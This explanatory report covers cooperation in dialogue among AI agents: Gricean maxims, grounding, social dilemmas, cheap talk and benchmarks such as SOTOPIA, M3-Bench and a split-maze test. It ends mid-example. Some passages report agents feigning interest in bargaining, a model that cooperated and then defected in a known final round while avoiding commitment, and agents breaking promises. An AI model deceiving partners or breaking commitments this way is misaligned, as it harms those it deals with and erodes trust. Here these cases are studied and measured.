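# Cooperation in Dialogue Among Conversational AI Agents

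## What does it mean for a conversational agent to cooperate?

A conversational agent is an AI system that pursues a task by exchanging messages in ordinary language. Most such systems now run on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. The agent's partner in a conversation may be a person or another agent. The agent usually acts for a principal, such as a customer who wants a refund or a company that wants to avoid paying one. Researchers who study cooperation among these agents examine whether they can get things done together by talking. In this research, "cooperation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

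Cooperation in dialogue has two meanings. In the first, speakers cooperate when they make themselves understood, answer what their partner asked and clear up misunderstandings. In the second, a party cooperates when it acts so that its partner or the group does better, whether or not it gains by doing so. Either can occur without the other. A swindler explains an offer clearly because the victim has to understand it before accepting, while a well-meaning friend who says "put it over there" on the telephone is trying to help but can't be understood. Davies (2000) argued that writers on dialogue tend to confuse the philosopher Paul Grice's technical term "cooperation" with the everyday notion. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI agents. Polite, relevant replies show that an agent can hold a conversation, but not that it acts to benefit its partner or the group.

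### Making oneself understood

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that people in a conversation recognise a common purpose, or at least an accepted direction, which rules out some remarks at each point. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He placed four groups of maxims under the principle. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Under Quality, they should say nothing that they believe is false or lack evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and good order. Grice thought the same expectations applied outside conversation. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

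The maxims explain how people convey more than they say. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by an immobilised car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say whether the garage is open or has petrol to sell. But the remark would be irrelevant unless he thought so, and the driver has no reason to think he is being irrelevant, so the driver can infer that he means petrol is probably available there. Grice called this kind of implied meaning a conversational implicature. It depends on the listener presuming that the speaker is cooperating, so a speaker can use it to deceive without saying anything false, as the passer-by would if he knew the garage had shut.

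Grice considered whether speakers should follow the maxims because something like a contract binds them, but he gave this up as a general account, partly because it fits quarrels badly. He preferred to think that anyone who wants to inform others, learn from them or influence them has an interest in talk that follows the maxims. On this view, even a thoroughly selfish speaker has a reason to be intelligible, though Grice was not certain that he could show the view was right.

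Grice's account deals with what a speaker should contribute, but not with how the speaker finds out whether the contribution was understood, which the psychologist Herbert Clark spent much of his career studying. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses "common ground" to mean the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and believe they share. Grounding is the process of adding to it. One speaker presents an utterance, and the partner either accepts it, by giving some evidence of having understood, or starts a repair. In a recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. On this view, Alan had uttered the question but did not succeed in asking it until Barbara understood him.

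Evidence of understanding can be slight, such as a nod, an "uh huh", or a next remark that fits. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for these positive signs and don't settle for the absence of complaints. They stop looking when understanding is good enough for the purpose at hand. Someone taking down a book's identification number reads it back, for example, because that task requires more precision than listening to gossip.

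Grounding is also how two people come to share a name for a thing. Brennan, in *Processes that Shape Conversation and their Implications for Computational Linguistics*, describes an experiment in which two people who could not see each other had to put identical sets of picture cards in the same order. The director, who knew the order, struggled to describe one abstract figure, mentioning a diagonal square, then a triangle, then something "almost like a person". Her partner suggested a monk praying, and she agreed. In the next round the card was "that monk praying", and later just "the monk". Twenty-four pairs discussed this figure and arrived at nearly twenty-four different descriptions. Such descriptions are also specific to the pair. Speakers with a new partner were more likely to go back to the ordinary word for an object.

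Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had earlier measured how much effort this saves. Eight pairs of students arranged the same twelve figures six times. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, while their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute this pattern to partners trying to limit their combined work. A speaker will often offer a rough description and let the listener help fix it when refining it alone would take longer.

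That is a fairly demanding standard for an artificial partner. An agent that writes a full, faultless description every time is clear, but it makes no use of what the pair has already settled. A conversation between a person and a machine may also go smoothly more because of the person than the machine. Brennan reports that people tended to adopt a simulated computer partner's terms even when the computer had apparently understood the ones they used first.

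### Who gains from the help

Cooperation in the senses described so far does not require goodwill. Grice remarked that two people mending a car share the immediate aim of getting it to run, though each may be planning to drive off and leave the other stranded. Judging whether a party cooperates in its effects on others requires knowing which outcomes benefit whom, and this varies considerably between tasks.

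In a common-interest task, all parties gain or lose together. An example is two agents that each see part of a maze and must agree on one route through it. Neither gains by lying or holding back, so if they fail, the likely causes are poor communication, poor reasoning or poor coordination, meaning that they failed to fit their actions together.

In a mixed-motive task, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a couple may both want to spend the evening together rather than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each needs the other's agreement, but each also has a reason to hold out for the event they prefer. Buyers and sellers are in much the same position, and so are the agents that negotiate for them.

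In some tasks, an agent loses almost nothing by helping and gains nothing, such as when it only has to forward a file it already has open. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent between helping and refusing. If an agent understands the request and can forward the file but does not, then, unlike in other tasks, the refusal cannot be explained by a conflict of interest or by what the agent would lose by helping.

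### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive task is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked with the RAND Corporation and in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. The story about prisoners came afterwards, from the mathematician Albert Tucker. Stripped of the story, it is a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Arbital, an online reference site, gives it with these payoffs, A's first and B's second:

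| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting leaves A one point better off in both cases, so it is A's dominant action, the one that gives a player more points whatever the other player does. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B, and both defect and get 1 each.

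That result is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own action. A player who alone switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. But moving from 1 each to 2 each is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. (Moving from 3 and 0 to 2 and 2 is not one, because A loses a point, even though the total rises.) The game's only equilibrium can therefore be improved on in a way that both players want but neither can bring about alone. A social dilemma is any situation with this structure, whether it involves two parties or many. For example, lakeside residents are in one if each finds it convenient to dump rubbish in the water.

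The argument requires each player to know only his or her own payoffs. Trust does not weaken the conclusion, because if A becomes certain that B will cooperate, A has learned that defecting will yield a payoff of 3.

When the game is repeated, players can reward cooperation and punish defection. But if both know which round is the last, they will defect in it because there are no later rounds to protect. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect what follows, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not defect in all of their hundred rounds.

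### What talk can settle

The two players in the table choose without communicating. Discussing the choice first might help them, depending on what kind of talk is available. Most of what conversational agents write to one another in experiments is cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) disagree with economists who dismiss such messages because lying carries no penalty, and with those who assume that communication will lead players to an efficient outcome. They point out that talk can affect payoffs indirectly, because people act on what they hear.

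In their simplest case, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill does not. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she and the employer want the same match, so she tells the truth and the employer has good reason to believe her. If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, her claim to high ability carries no information, because she would make it either way. In an intermediate case, she would like to exaggerate a little but not a lot. Vague statements can then be credible even when precise ones are not.

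Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a speaker's statements about what it is going to do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it.

The stag hunt, a game based on a story from Rousseau, shows how a credible message can help two players cooperate. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Neither action is dominant, and there are two Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but hunting stag is risky. If a hunter thinks the partner is equally likely to do either, the expected payoff is 2 from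 the stag and 3 from the hare. The stag is the better choice only when the chance that the partner will join in is above three in four. An announcement can supply that assurance. If the partner believes "I am going for the stag", the partner will go too, and the speaker's best choice is then to hunt stag as announced. With these payoffs, a hare hunter gains nothing by luring the other to the stag, so there is no motive to lie.

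The game theorist Robert Aumann showed that the last point depends on how much each outcome is worth. Suppose each hunter gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, while a hunter who goes after rabbits alone gets 8 because there is no competition. A hunter who plans to hunt rabbits then prefers the other to hunt the stag, and so will announce "stag" whatever the real plan. Aumann concluded that the announcement is worthless. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. In *Pre-Play Communications And Credibility*, Charness tested the disagreement on human players, with one of the two sending a message, and found "impressive coordination" when the sender chose the message before the action. That result doesn't refute Aumann's logic, but Farrell and Rabin's suspicion better predicted what people did.

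In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. If B believes A's promise and cooperates, A gets 2 points by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because B's cooperation is worth two extra points to A whatever A intends to do. B also earns more by defecting, even if B believes the promise, so talk gives neither player a selfish reason to cooperate.

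This argument assumes purely selfish players. Farrell and Rabin note that real people, playing for moderate stakes, often behave as if they wanted to cooperate as long as the other player does. For them the game is in effect a stag hunt, and a promise can help. So an agent that cooperates after a chat may be acting on something besides the points in the table, rather than miscalculating.

Human experiments suggest that the structure of the game still matters. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares talking with seeing what other players did in the previous round, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and the game of chicken. Talking worked better in games where messages should be credible, and worse in games where they should not be. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when one side holds all the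 private information. This is some reason to study agents in dialogue and not only agents that exchange one announcement each.

### From travel desks to talking agents

The first programs that cooperated in dialogue did the work of clerks. GUS, which Daniel Bobrow and colleagues described in 1977, acted as a travel agent, asking for details such as the destination and date until it had filled every blank in its form. Task-oriented dialogue systems, such as those that book tables and flights, followed that pattern for decades. A more ambitious line of work treated utterances as steps in a speaker's plan. Around 1980, James Allen and Raymond Perrault built a program for a railway information desk that inferred a traveller's goal, so it could answer a question about a departure time and add the platform without being asked.

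An agent can infer a customer's plan without sharing it. In 1990 Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed a theory of shared plans, in which two partners need mutual beliefs about how they will do the job and who intends to do which part. Private plans that happen to fit together are not enough. At about the same time, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque argued in their work on teamwork that a team member who discovers that the goal is already met, or is impossible, must tell the others rather than just quit. These theories were precise enough for programmers to build on, but somebody had to write out the possible plans for each new subject by hand.

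Learning from examples removed much of that labour and drew attention to conflicts of interest. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Some of the agents learned to feign interest in an item they did not value so they could concede it later. In 2022 Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a planning program to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Over 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

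Both systems needed training for their particular game. In 2023 researchers began giving general-purpose language models roles and letting them talk to each other. In CAMEL, an early example by Guohao Li and colleagues, a person supplies an idea and two roles, such as a stock trader and a programmer who are to develop a trading program. One copy of the model then plays the user and gives instructions, and another plays the assistant and carries them out. The conversations often produced usable work, but in some the assistant started giving the orders or repeated an instruction instead of acting on it, or the two kept thanking each other and saying goodbye. CAMEL gave both roles a common task. SOTOPIA, a test environment from later the same year, also gave each character a private goal, and some of those goals conflicted.

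## How is cooperation in dialogue measured?

When agents have conflicting goals, like those in SOTOPIA, testers can measure cooperation in different ways. Suppose a buyer and a seller part on friendly terms at a price that suits only the seller. One tester might check whether a sale took place, another might add up their combined gains, and a third might ask a reader how the conversation went. These measures often give different results, so a claim that one model cooperates better than another means little unless we know which measure was used.

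### Success, gaps and shares

Joint task success works best as a measure for common-interest tasks. For example, a program can check whether two agents that need a route through a maze reach the exit. But the score doesn't show why a pair failed. The pair scores zero whether an agent refused to pass on what it knew or misunderstood the question, so telling unwillingness from inability requires a different kind of experiment.

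The solo-team gap is the difference between the scores of a single agent and a pair on the same work. Suppose one agent with all the information solves 60 problems out of 100, while two copies of it, each holding half the information, solve 40 by talking. The gap is 20 points, or a third of the solo score. Since the model and the problems are the same, the loss must come from dividing the work and having to communicate. Researchers have measured this gap for pairs that solve mazes and, in CooperBench, for pairs that write software. The gap needs to be read alongside the solo score because a weak model may appear to cooperate very well. A model that solves only 5 problems alone can't lose more than 5 points in a pair.

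In a social dilemma there may be no task to complete, only payoffs. Tests built on such games, CoopEval among them, need a measure of how much the parties got out of the situation compared with what they could have got. The attainable share provides one:

attainable share = (payoff − all-defect payoff) / (all-cooperate payoff − all-defect payoff)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the two players' points add up to 4 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 3 if only one defects. Mutual cooperation therefore has a share of (4 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1, mutual defection has a share of 0, and exploitation has a share of (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. The 0.5 averages two very different individual results. The defector, with 3 points, has a share of (3 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 2, which is twice the gain from mutual cooperation. The cooperator, with 0 points, has a share of (0 − 1) / (2 − 1) = −1, which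 is worse than if both had defected.

Repetition makes the problem worse. If two players cooperate for nine rounds and one of them defects in the tenth, they earn 39 points together. Full cooperation would have earned 40 and full defection 20, so the share is (39 − 20)/(40 − 20), or 0.95. That looks like near-perfect cooperation, even though one player defected in the last round.

The share can also fall below zero, because a failed attempt at cooperation can leave a group worse off than no attempt. In the stag hunt, if one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare, they get 3 in total. They would have got 6 if both had hunted hares and 8 if both had hunted the stag, so the share is −1.5.

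*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the same idea to 24 mixed-motive games. Its efficiency gap is the group's shortfall from the best attainable total, divided by the difference between that total and a reference total. When the reference is all-defect play, the gap equals one minus the attainable share. The reference can differ between games, and this affects the result. A group that earns 30 of a possible 40 points has a share of 0.5 if the reference is 20, and 0.75 if it is 0.

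### Ratings, promises and an invented conversation

When there are no payoffs, or when it matters how the parties talk to each other, testers use ratings. A person or a model judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) reads the transcript and scores how fully each party achieved its goal, how the conversation affected their relationship and whether anyone broke a rule.

Process measures instead count what the speakers did along the way, such as how many of a partner's questions they answered. For promises, Xie and colleagues extract the commitments from an agent's messages and check them against its later actions:

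promises kept = 1 − (promises broken) / (promises made, or 1 if there were none)

An agent that breaks one promise out of four scores 0.75. An agent that never promises anything scores a perfect 1, so the score should be reported with the number of promises made.

The following conversation and its ratings are invented. Two agents act for neighbours, Ana and Ben, whose shared fence has blown down. A new fence is worth £300 to each of them. Ana's agent has a builder's quote for £480, and Ben's agent has one for £400. Ana's agent asks whether Ben has a cheaper quote and whether the builder may come through Ben's garden. Ben's agent replies warmly that using the garden is no trouble, but overlooks the question about quotes. Ana's agent promises to book the £480 builder and does so. Ben's agent thanks Ana's agent for all its help and promises to send half the money once the fence is up, but never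 sends it.

Ana has paid £480 for a fence worth £300 to her, a loss of £180, and Ben has gained £300. Together they are £120 better off. If they had taken the £400 quote, they would have been £200 better off, and without a fence they would have gained nothing.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Joint task success | 1 out of 1, since the fence is up |
| Solo-team gap in success | 0, since one agent with both quotes would also have got a fence |
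| Attainable share | 120 / 200 = 0.6 |
| Ratings from the chat alone | goals 8 and 9 out of 10; relationship +3 on a scale from −5 to 5 |
| Ratings by someone who also sees the bank records | goals 2 and 10; relationship −4 |
| Questions answered by Ben's agent | 1 out of 2 |
| Promises kept | 1 for Ana's agent, 0 for Ben's |

The measures in the first two rows show no problem. The attainable share reflects the £80 that the pair wasted but not the £240 that Ben kept, because money that moves between neighbours leaves their total unchanged. Only the promise count, or a rater who knows about the missing payment, can reveal that Ben kept the £240.

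### SOTOPIA

Most of the rating work builds on *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which tests agents in everyday social situations where nobody can write down a payoff table. The researchers had GPT-4 draft the scenarios and characters, then checked them by hand and threw out a tenth of the scenarios, leaving 90. Each of the 40 characters has an occupation, a personality, moral values, a way of making decisions and a secret. Each scenario was used with five pairs of characters, making 450 tasks.

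In one scenario, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, the seller's is to get at least $90, and neither sees the other's goal. What else they know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret, acquaintances see a name, an occupation and a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. On each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. A conversation ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people could usually finish within it.

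Raters then score each character on seven dimensions. The scales for secrets and social rules go no higher than zero because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and lawful, polite behaviour as the minimum expected. To test whether GPT-4 could do the rating, they had several crowd workers score each of 200 conversations, then compared GPT-4's scores with the workers' averages. The workers' agreement with each other was moderate, at 0.503 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so their scores were a fairly imprecise standard. The last two columns below show correlations between GPT-4's scores and the workers' averages, where 1 means that the two rose and fell together exactly and 0 means that they had no such connection.

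| Dimension | What it covers | Range | Correlation, models playing | Correlation, people playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | reaching one's private goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | money, and longer-term gains such as job security | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | ties to the partner, and reputation | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | natural behaviour that fits the character | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
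| Social rules | social norms and laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | learning something new and important | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Secret | keeping private what one wants private | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | not given |

GPT-4's scores matched human ratings well on goals and fairly well on money and relationships. They matched much less well on secrets and social rules, where GPT-4 often scored agents higher than people did. Its scores are therefore a weaker guide to whether agents behave acceptably than to whether they behave effectively. The mismatch may be partly due to how little the scores varied. The four models in the study averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 for social rules on a scale that runs down to −10, and a correlation is hard to establish when nearly every score is the same.

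Among those models, GPT-4 had the highest average goal score at 7.62, followed by GPT-3.5 with 6.45, Meta's Llama 2 with 5.38 and MosaicML's MPT with 4.10. Zhou and colleagues then had people attempt the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a model. In 40 conversations between GPT-4 and a person, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 on goals and the people averaged 5.95. In another 20 conversations, between people only, the average was 6.15. The gap between GPT-4 and people is statistically significant, but choosing tasks that were hard for GPT-4 biased the comparison against it.

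The people won by bargaining harder than GPT-4. As a buyer with a target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering $454, so the price could only go up. A person in the same position opened at $400. When the two sides wanted different music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for their own choice. Sharing the songs is arguably more cooperative in the everyday sense, but the goal dimension gives higher scores for getting one's way. People also scored −0.60 on social rules when they played against GPT-4, which scored 0.

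*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. GPT-4o itself averages 8.19 on goals over the full set of tasks and 6.97 on the hard ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 8.42 and 6.64. Models that reason at length before answering do no better, with OpenAI's o1 at 8.09 and 6.65 and DeepSeek-R1 at 7.92 and 6.20. A small model with 7 billion parameters, which Wang and colleagues trained for this kind of task, scores highest, at 8.78 and 7.65. They tested nothing newer than early 2025, so how the leading models of late 2026 would score is unknown.

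The score of 7.65 doesn't show that models have overtaken people, who scored 6.15 in 2023, because the test has changed. The hard set now has 70 tasks, the judge is a different model, and the partner is GPT-4o rather than a person. The scales have also changed. Wang and colleagues list the financial dimension as running from 0 to 10, which would raise the highest possible average over the seven dimensions from about 5.7 to 6.4.

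### How far to trust a model judge

Model judges are good at identifying who won a game. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had agents play 22 social games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, in which the rules decide who wins. SOTOPIA-style ratings put the same player ahead as the rules did in 92.5% of comparisons. Ranking the models by their average ratings gave almost the same order as ranking them by their results, with a correlation of 0.98. But the winner of a game is fairly easy to identify, and a judge has less evidence in a conversation like Ana and Ben's, where the payment happens outside the chat.

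Subtler qualities are harder to measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of 300 individual samples of behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, the quality most relevant to detecting an agent that gives way too easily. Agreement was higher when the ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models, reaching 0.78 for guardedness. These figures are somewhat inflated because the samples were chosen to cover a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation. A judge that can rank models over many conversations may therefore still be unreliable on a single conversation.

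Pooling scores across criteria can also make a model judge look better than it is. In *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated characters with emotions, trained linguists and a model judge rated the same material. Their agreement was 0.825 with all criteria pooled, but only 0.732 on the single criterion where they agreed most. The pooled figure gives the judge credit for reflecting the fact that some criteria usually get higher marks than others. The comparison couldn't test the judge on social rules because the characters broke almost none. SOTOPIA has the same problem, which more conversations of the same kind won't solve because the test requires conversations in which someone breaks the rules.

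The judge's scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues took 50 SOTOPIA conversations and made eight versions of each that differed only by a space, a punctuation mark or a single word. The variance of the judge's goal scores across versions ranged from 0 to 0.6. The top of that range is a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale, more than the 0.59 points that separate GPT-4o from their trained model on the full set. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces this kind of error, so the ranking may well hold. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that are all in the same direction, such as the leniency over secrets and rules that Zhou and colleagues found.

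### Whom the agent talks to

Most tests use a model as the partner, because people are slow and expensive. It is uncertain whether the resulting scores carry over to people, and SOTOPIA gives some reason for doubt. Its human participants averaged 16.8 words per turn, while GPT-4 averaged 45.5. GPT-4 also restated what its partner had said before answering, which did much of the grounding for both sides. An agent tested with such a partner has had little practice with people who write very short messages and expect to be understood.

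GPT-4 may also be a less reliable judge when people play the characters. Its agreement with human raters on financial benefits was 0.62 when models played them but 0.34 when people did. Agreement held up only on goals and social rules, and on social rules it was already modest when models played the characters.

Even when both speakers are models, a model's score depends partly on its partner. In one SOTOPIA scenario, two characters try to find out whether they have a friend in common. GPT-4 asked, but Llama 2 didn't answer, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed the task. Zhou and colleagues also found that weak partners lowered the overall scores of the models paired with them.

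He and colleagues respond with a tournament in which each of ten models plays every game in every role against the others, for 4,588 games in all. The results show that a single pairing or a single game can mislead. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came last overall but first in three of the games. GPT-5-mini was the best at finding hidden saboteurs in the game Resistance but only middling as a saboteur.

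A tournament has its own bias, though. It awards each comparison to the player with the higher score, so two agents that cooperate fully and earn the same amount only tie. In the bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half. He and colleagues count this as a strategic weakness because the opponent gains more. But the model might equally be accepting poor deals to avoid getting no deal, and comparing the players' scores does not show which explanation is correct.

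*Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that an uncooperative player can lower everyone's score, including its own, and so look no worse than the players it harmed. The paper therefore also compares how the group does when two models take the same seat in separate games of the same kind, against identical opponents. If the group does badly only when one of them is present, it is easier to tell which model is responsible.

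### What outcomes miss

Even when partners are carefully chosen, a betrayal in the tenth round barely lowers the attainable share. Xie and colleagues' M3-Bench suite tries to catch such cases by scoring each game in three ways. Fixed rules score what an agent did. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the reasons the agent gave for its moves. The judge also sorts each message into one of 15 types, such as a promise, a threat or a concession, and compares the agent's words with its later actions. Fifty people and eleven models from 2025 and early 2026 played the 24 games, with and without conversation.

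In one ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the stated reasons and messages of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, gave some warning that it would defect, but its earlier moves gave none. Kimi cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which both models knew in advance would be the last. On a scale of 0 to 100, Kimi's behaviour score was 95 in the first three rounds and 93 in the next six, then dropped to 12 in the last. Between the first three rounds and the next six, the self-interest in its stated reasons rose from 34 to 63, and the strength of its commitments fell from 79 to 55.

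The promise formula might have missed it as well. Kimi kept up a friendly tone but avoided committing itself about the final round, so it broke no promise. In another of Xie and colleagues' examples, the agent did break one. It said in round nine that it would cooperate to the end, then defected in round ten.

Across the suite, the models built for long reasoning gave good reasons but communicated poorly. In the hardest group of games, where players hold private information or hidden roles, GPT-5 pro scored 92.0 for reasoning and 66.8 for communication, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94.0 and 58.0. Claude Opus 4.5's two scores were close, at 84.7 and 86.8. Xie and colleagues call the pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". It would not show in the behaviour scores, where GPT-5 pro's 82.2 is slightly above the human score of 80.7.

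They also conclude that people are markedly more consistent than models across behaviour, reasoning and communication. Their averages support this for the reasoning models but not for the best of the other models. In the hardest games, people's three scores span 7.2 points, while GPT-5.1's span 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5's span 2.1. Each model's scores also span a smaller range than people's in the three easier groups of games. Averages can hide variation within individual games, so the claim may hold there, but it is too broad as stated.

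The reasoning score is based on the reasons a model writes down, which may not be the ones that produced its move, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The behaviour score depends on a view of how one ought to play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives equal weight to six things, one of which is retaliating after the other side defects, so a player that never retaliates loses marks.

Shoresh and colleagues instead ask which habits go with doing well in games. In each round, agents talk in pairs, then privately predict what the others will do, then all act at once. Eight models, from Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Small 3 to GPT-5, played 928 games of five kinds, with two to five players. The games included dividing the proceeds of a coalition, agreeing on a time that suits some players more than others, and fishing from a shared stock that can run out.

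Each model first received a single Elo rating, the system used for chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. GPT-5 came top with 1,603 and Mistral's model bottom with 1,420, which implies that GPT-5 should do better about 74% of the time, and it did so in roughly three quarters of cases. But in general the ratings predicted results only moderately well, with an accuracy of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the same models played without talking, the differences between them shrank considerably, which suggests that the games were testing more than calculation.

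Predictions improved when Shoresh and colleagues replaced the ratings with measures of each agent's behavior in the game at hand. These measures covered how well the agent predicted others, how easily others predicted it, how much its messages influenced its partners, how much their messages influenced it, how strongly it pressed its own claims, how far ahead it planned and how well it learned from earlier rounds. Accuracy rose to 0.75, and to 0.82 when the measures' weights could vary by game, even for models left out when the weights were set. Influence over others and being easy to predict mattered most, while planning and predicting others mattered least.

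It makes sense that being predictable helps in games where partners have to coordinate their actions, because a hunter who is known to go after the stag is easier to join. The result for influence is less certain. A model judge scored influence from 0 to 3 by reading the conversations and then the partners' private reasoning and decisions, and Shoresh and colleagues checked that judge only against another model. The two judges gave the same score 54% of the time and were within a point of each other 81% of the time, compared with 25% and 63% if both had picked scores at random. Influence was also measured in the same game whose result it predicts, so it may be a sign of winning as much as a cause.

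Agents that were easily swayed by others did worse in these results, as one would expect when winning means earning more than another player. An agent that gives way for the good of the group may raise everyone's payoff and still earn less than the others.

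## Can agents with the same goal work together by talking?

When two agents gain or lose together, a conflict of interest can't explain a failure. Two experiments, one with mazes and one with software, tested how well agents do in such tasks. In both, most pairs did much worse than a single agent doing the same work.

### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models from 2024 and 2025 a maze puzzle that most of them could at least partly solve alone. Each maze is a six-by-six grid drawn in text characters, with walls in about 30% of the cells. The shortest route from start to goal averages seven to nine moves. Two agents each get a copy of the maze with about half the cells replaced by question marks, and together the copies show the whole maze. The agents make one move at a time and must agree on each move before it counts. Stepping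 into a wall ends the game. The agents get no instructions on how to describe the maze or which of them should suggest the moves.

Each model faced three conditions, with 100 attempts at each:

- **Full map alone.** One agent sees the whole maze and writes out a route.
- **Split map alone.** One agent gets both half-hidden copies and has to combine them itself.
- **Split map with a partner.** Two copies of the same model get one half-hidden map each and have up to 50 turns to talk their way to the goal.

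A drop in performance from the full map to the split map shows how much difficulty a model has combining two partial maps. A further drop when the model works with a partner is the solo-team gap.

The score gives credit for getting part of the way. If *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position, then:

score = (a − b) / a

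Suppose the shortest route is eight moves long. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1. A pair that gets within two moves of the goal and then walks into a wall scores (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75, and a pair that hits a wall on its first move scores 0. A pair that wanders into a dead end ten moves from the goal and stops there scores (8 − 10) / 8 = −0.25. Agents can therefore have a middling average score even if they almost never reach the goal. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39 but finished only 1% of their mazes.

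With the full map, about half the models were close to perfect. About a third of them did significantly worse with the split map, and nearly all did worse still when they had to talk to a copy of themselves. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, declined the most. For example, two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.84, while two copies of the distilled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 0.36.

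GPT-5 was the main exception. Two copies of it averaged 0.99, and Davidson and colleagues traced the few apparent failures to the grading rather than the model. GPT-5 pairs also did nearly as well on grids of eight and ten rows, where pairs of other strong models scored considerably lower. So the gap isn't inherent to language models, since at least one model from 2025 had closed it on this task.

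Some of the gap might come from the way the test works. An agent working alone could review its whole route before submitting it, while a pair was committed to each move once both agreed to it. The instructions also told every agent that the game was timed and to hurry, which may have discouraged pairs from comparing maps first. But pairs could still work out the full route before their first move, and the better pairs tended to plan well ahead. The length of the conversations probably explains little of the gap. Long conversations can confuse a model, but these usually ended within 20 to 40 short messages, and pairs that failed had seldom run out of turns.

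### Row or column?

One conversation between two copies of xAI's Grok 3 shows how a pair can fail without either agent doing anything obviously foolish. The start is in the top left corner, at (1,1). Only the first agent can see that the cell to the right is open, and only the second can see that the cell below is a wall. Together, they have enough information to work out that they should move right.

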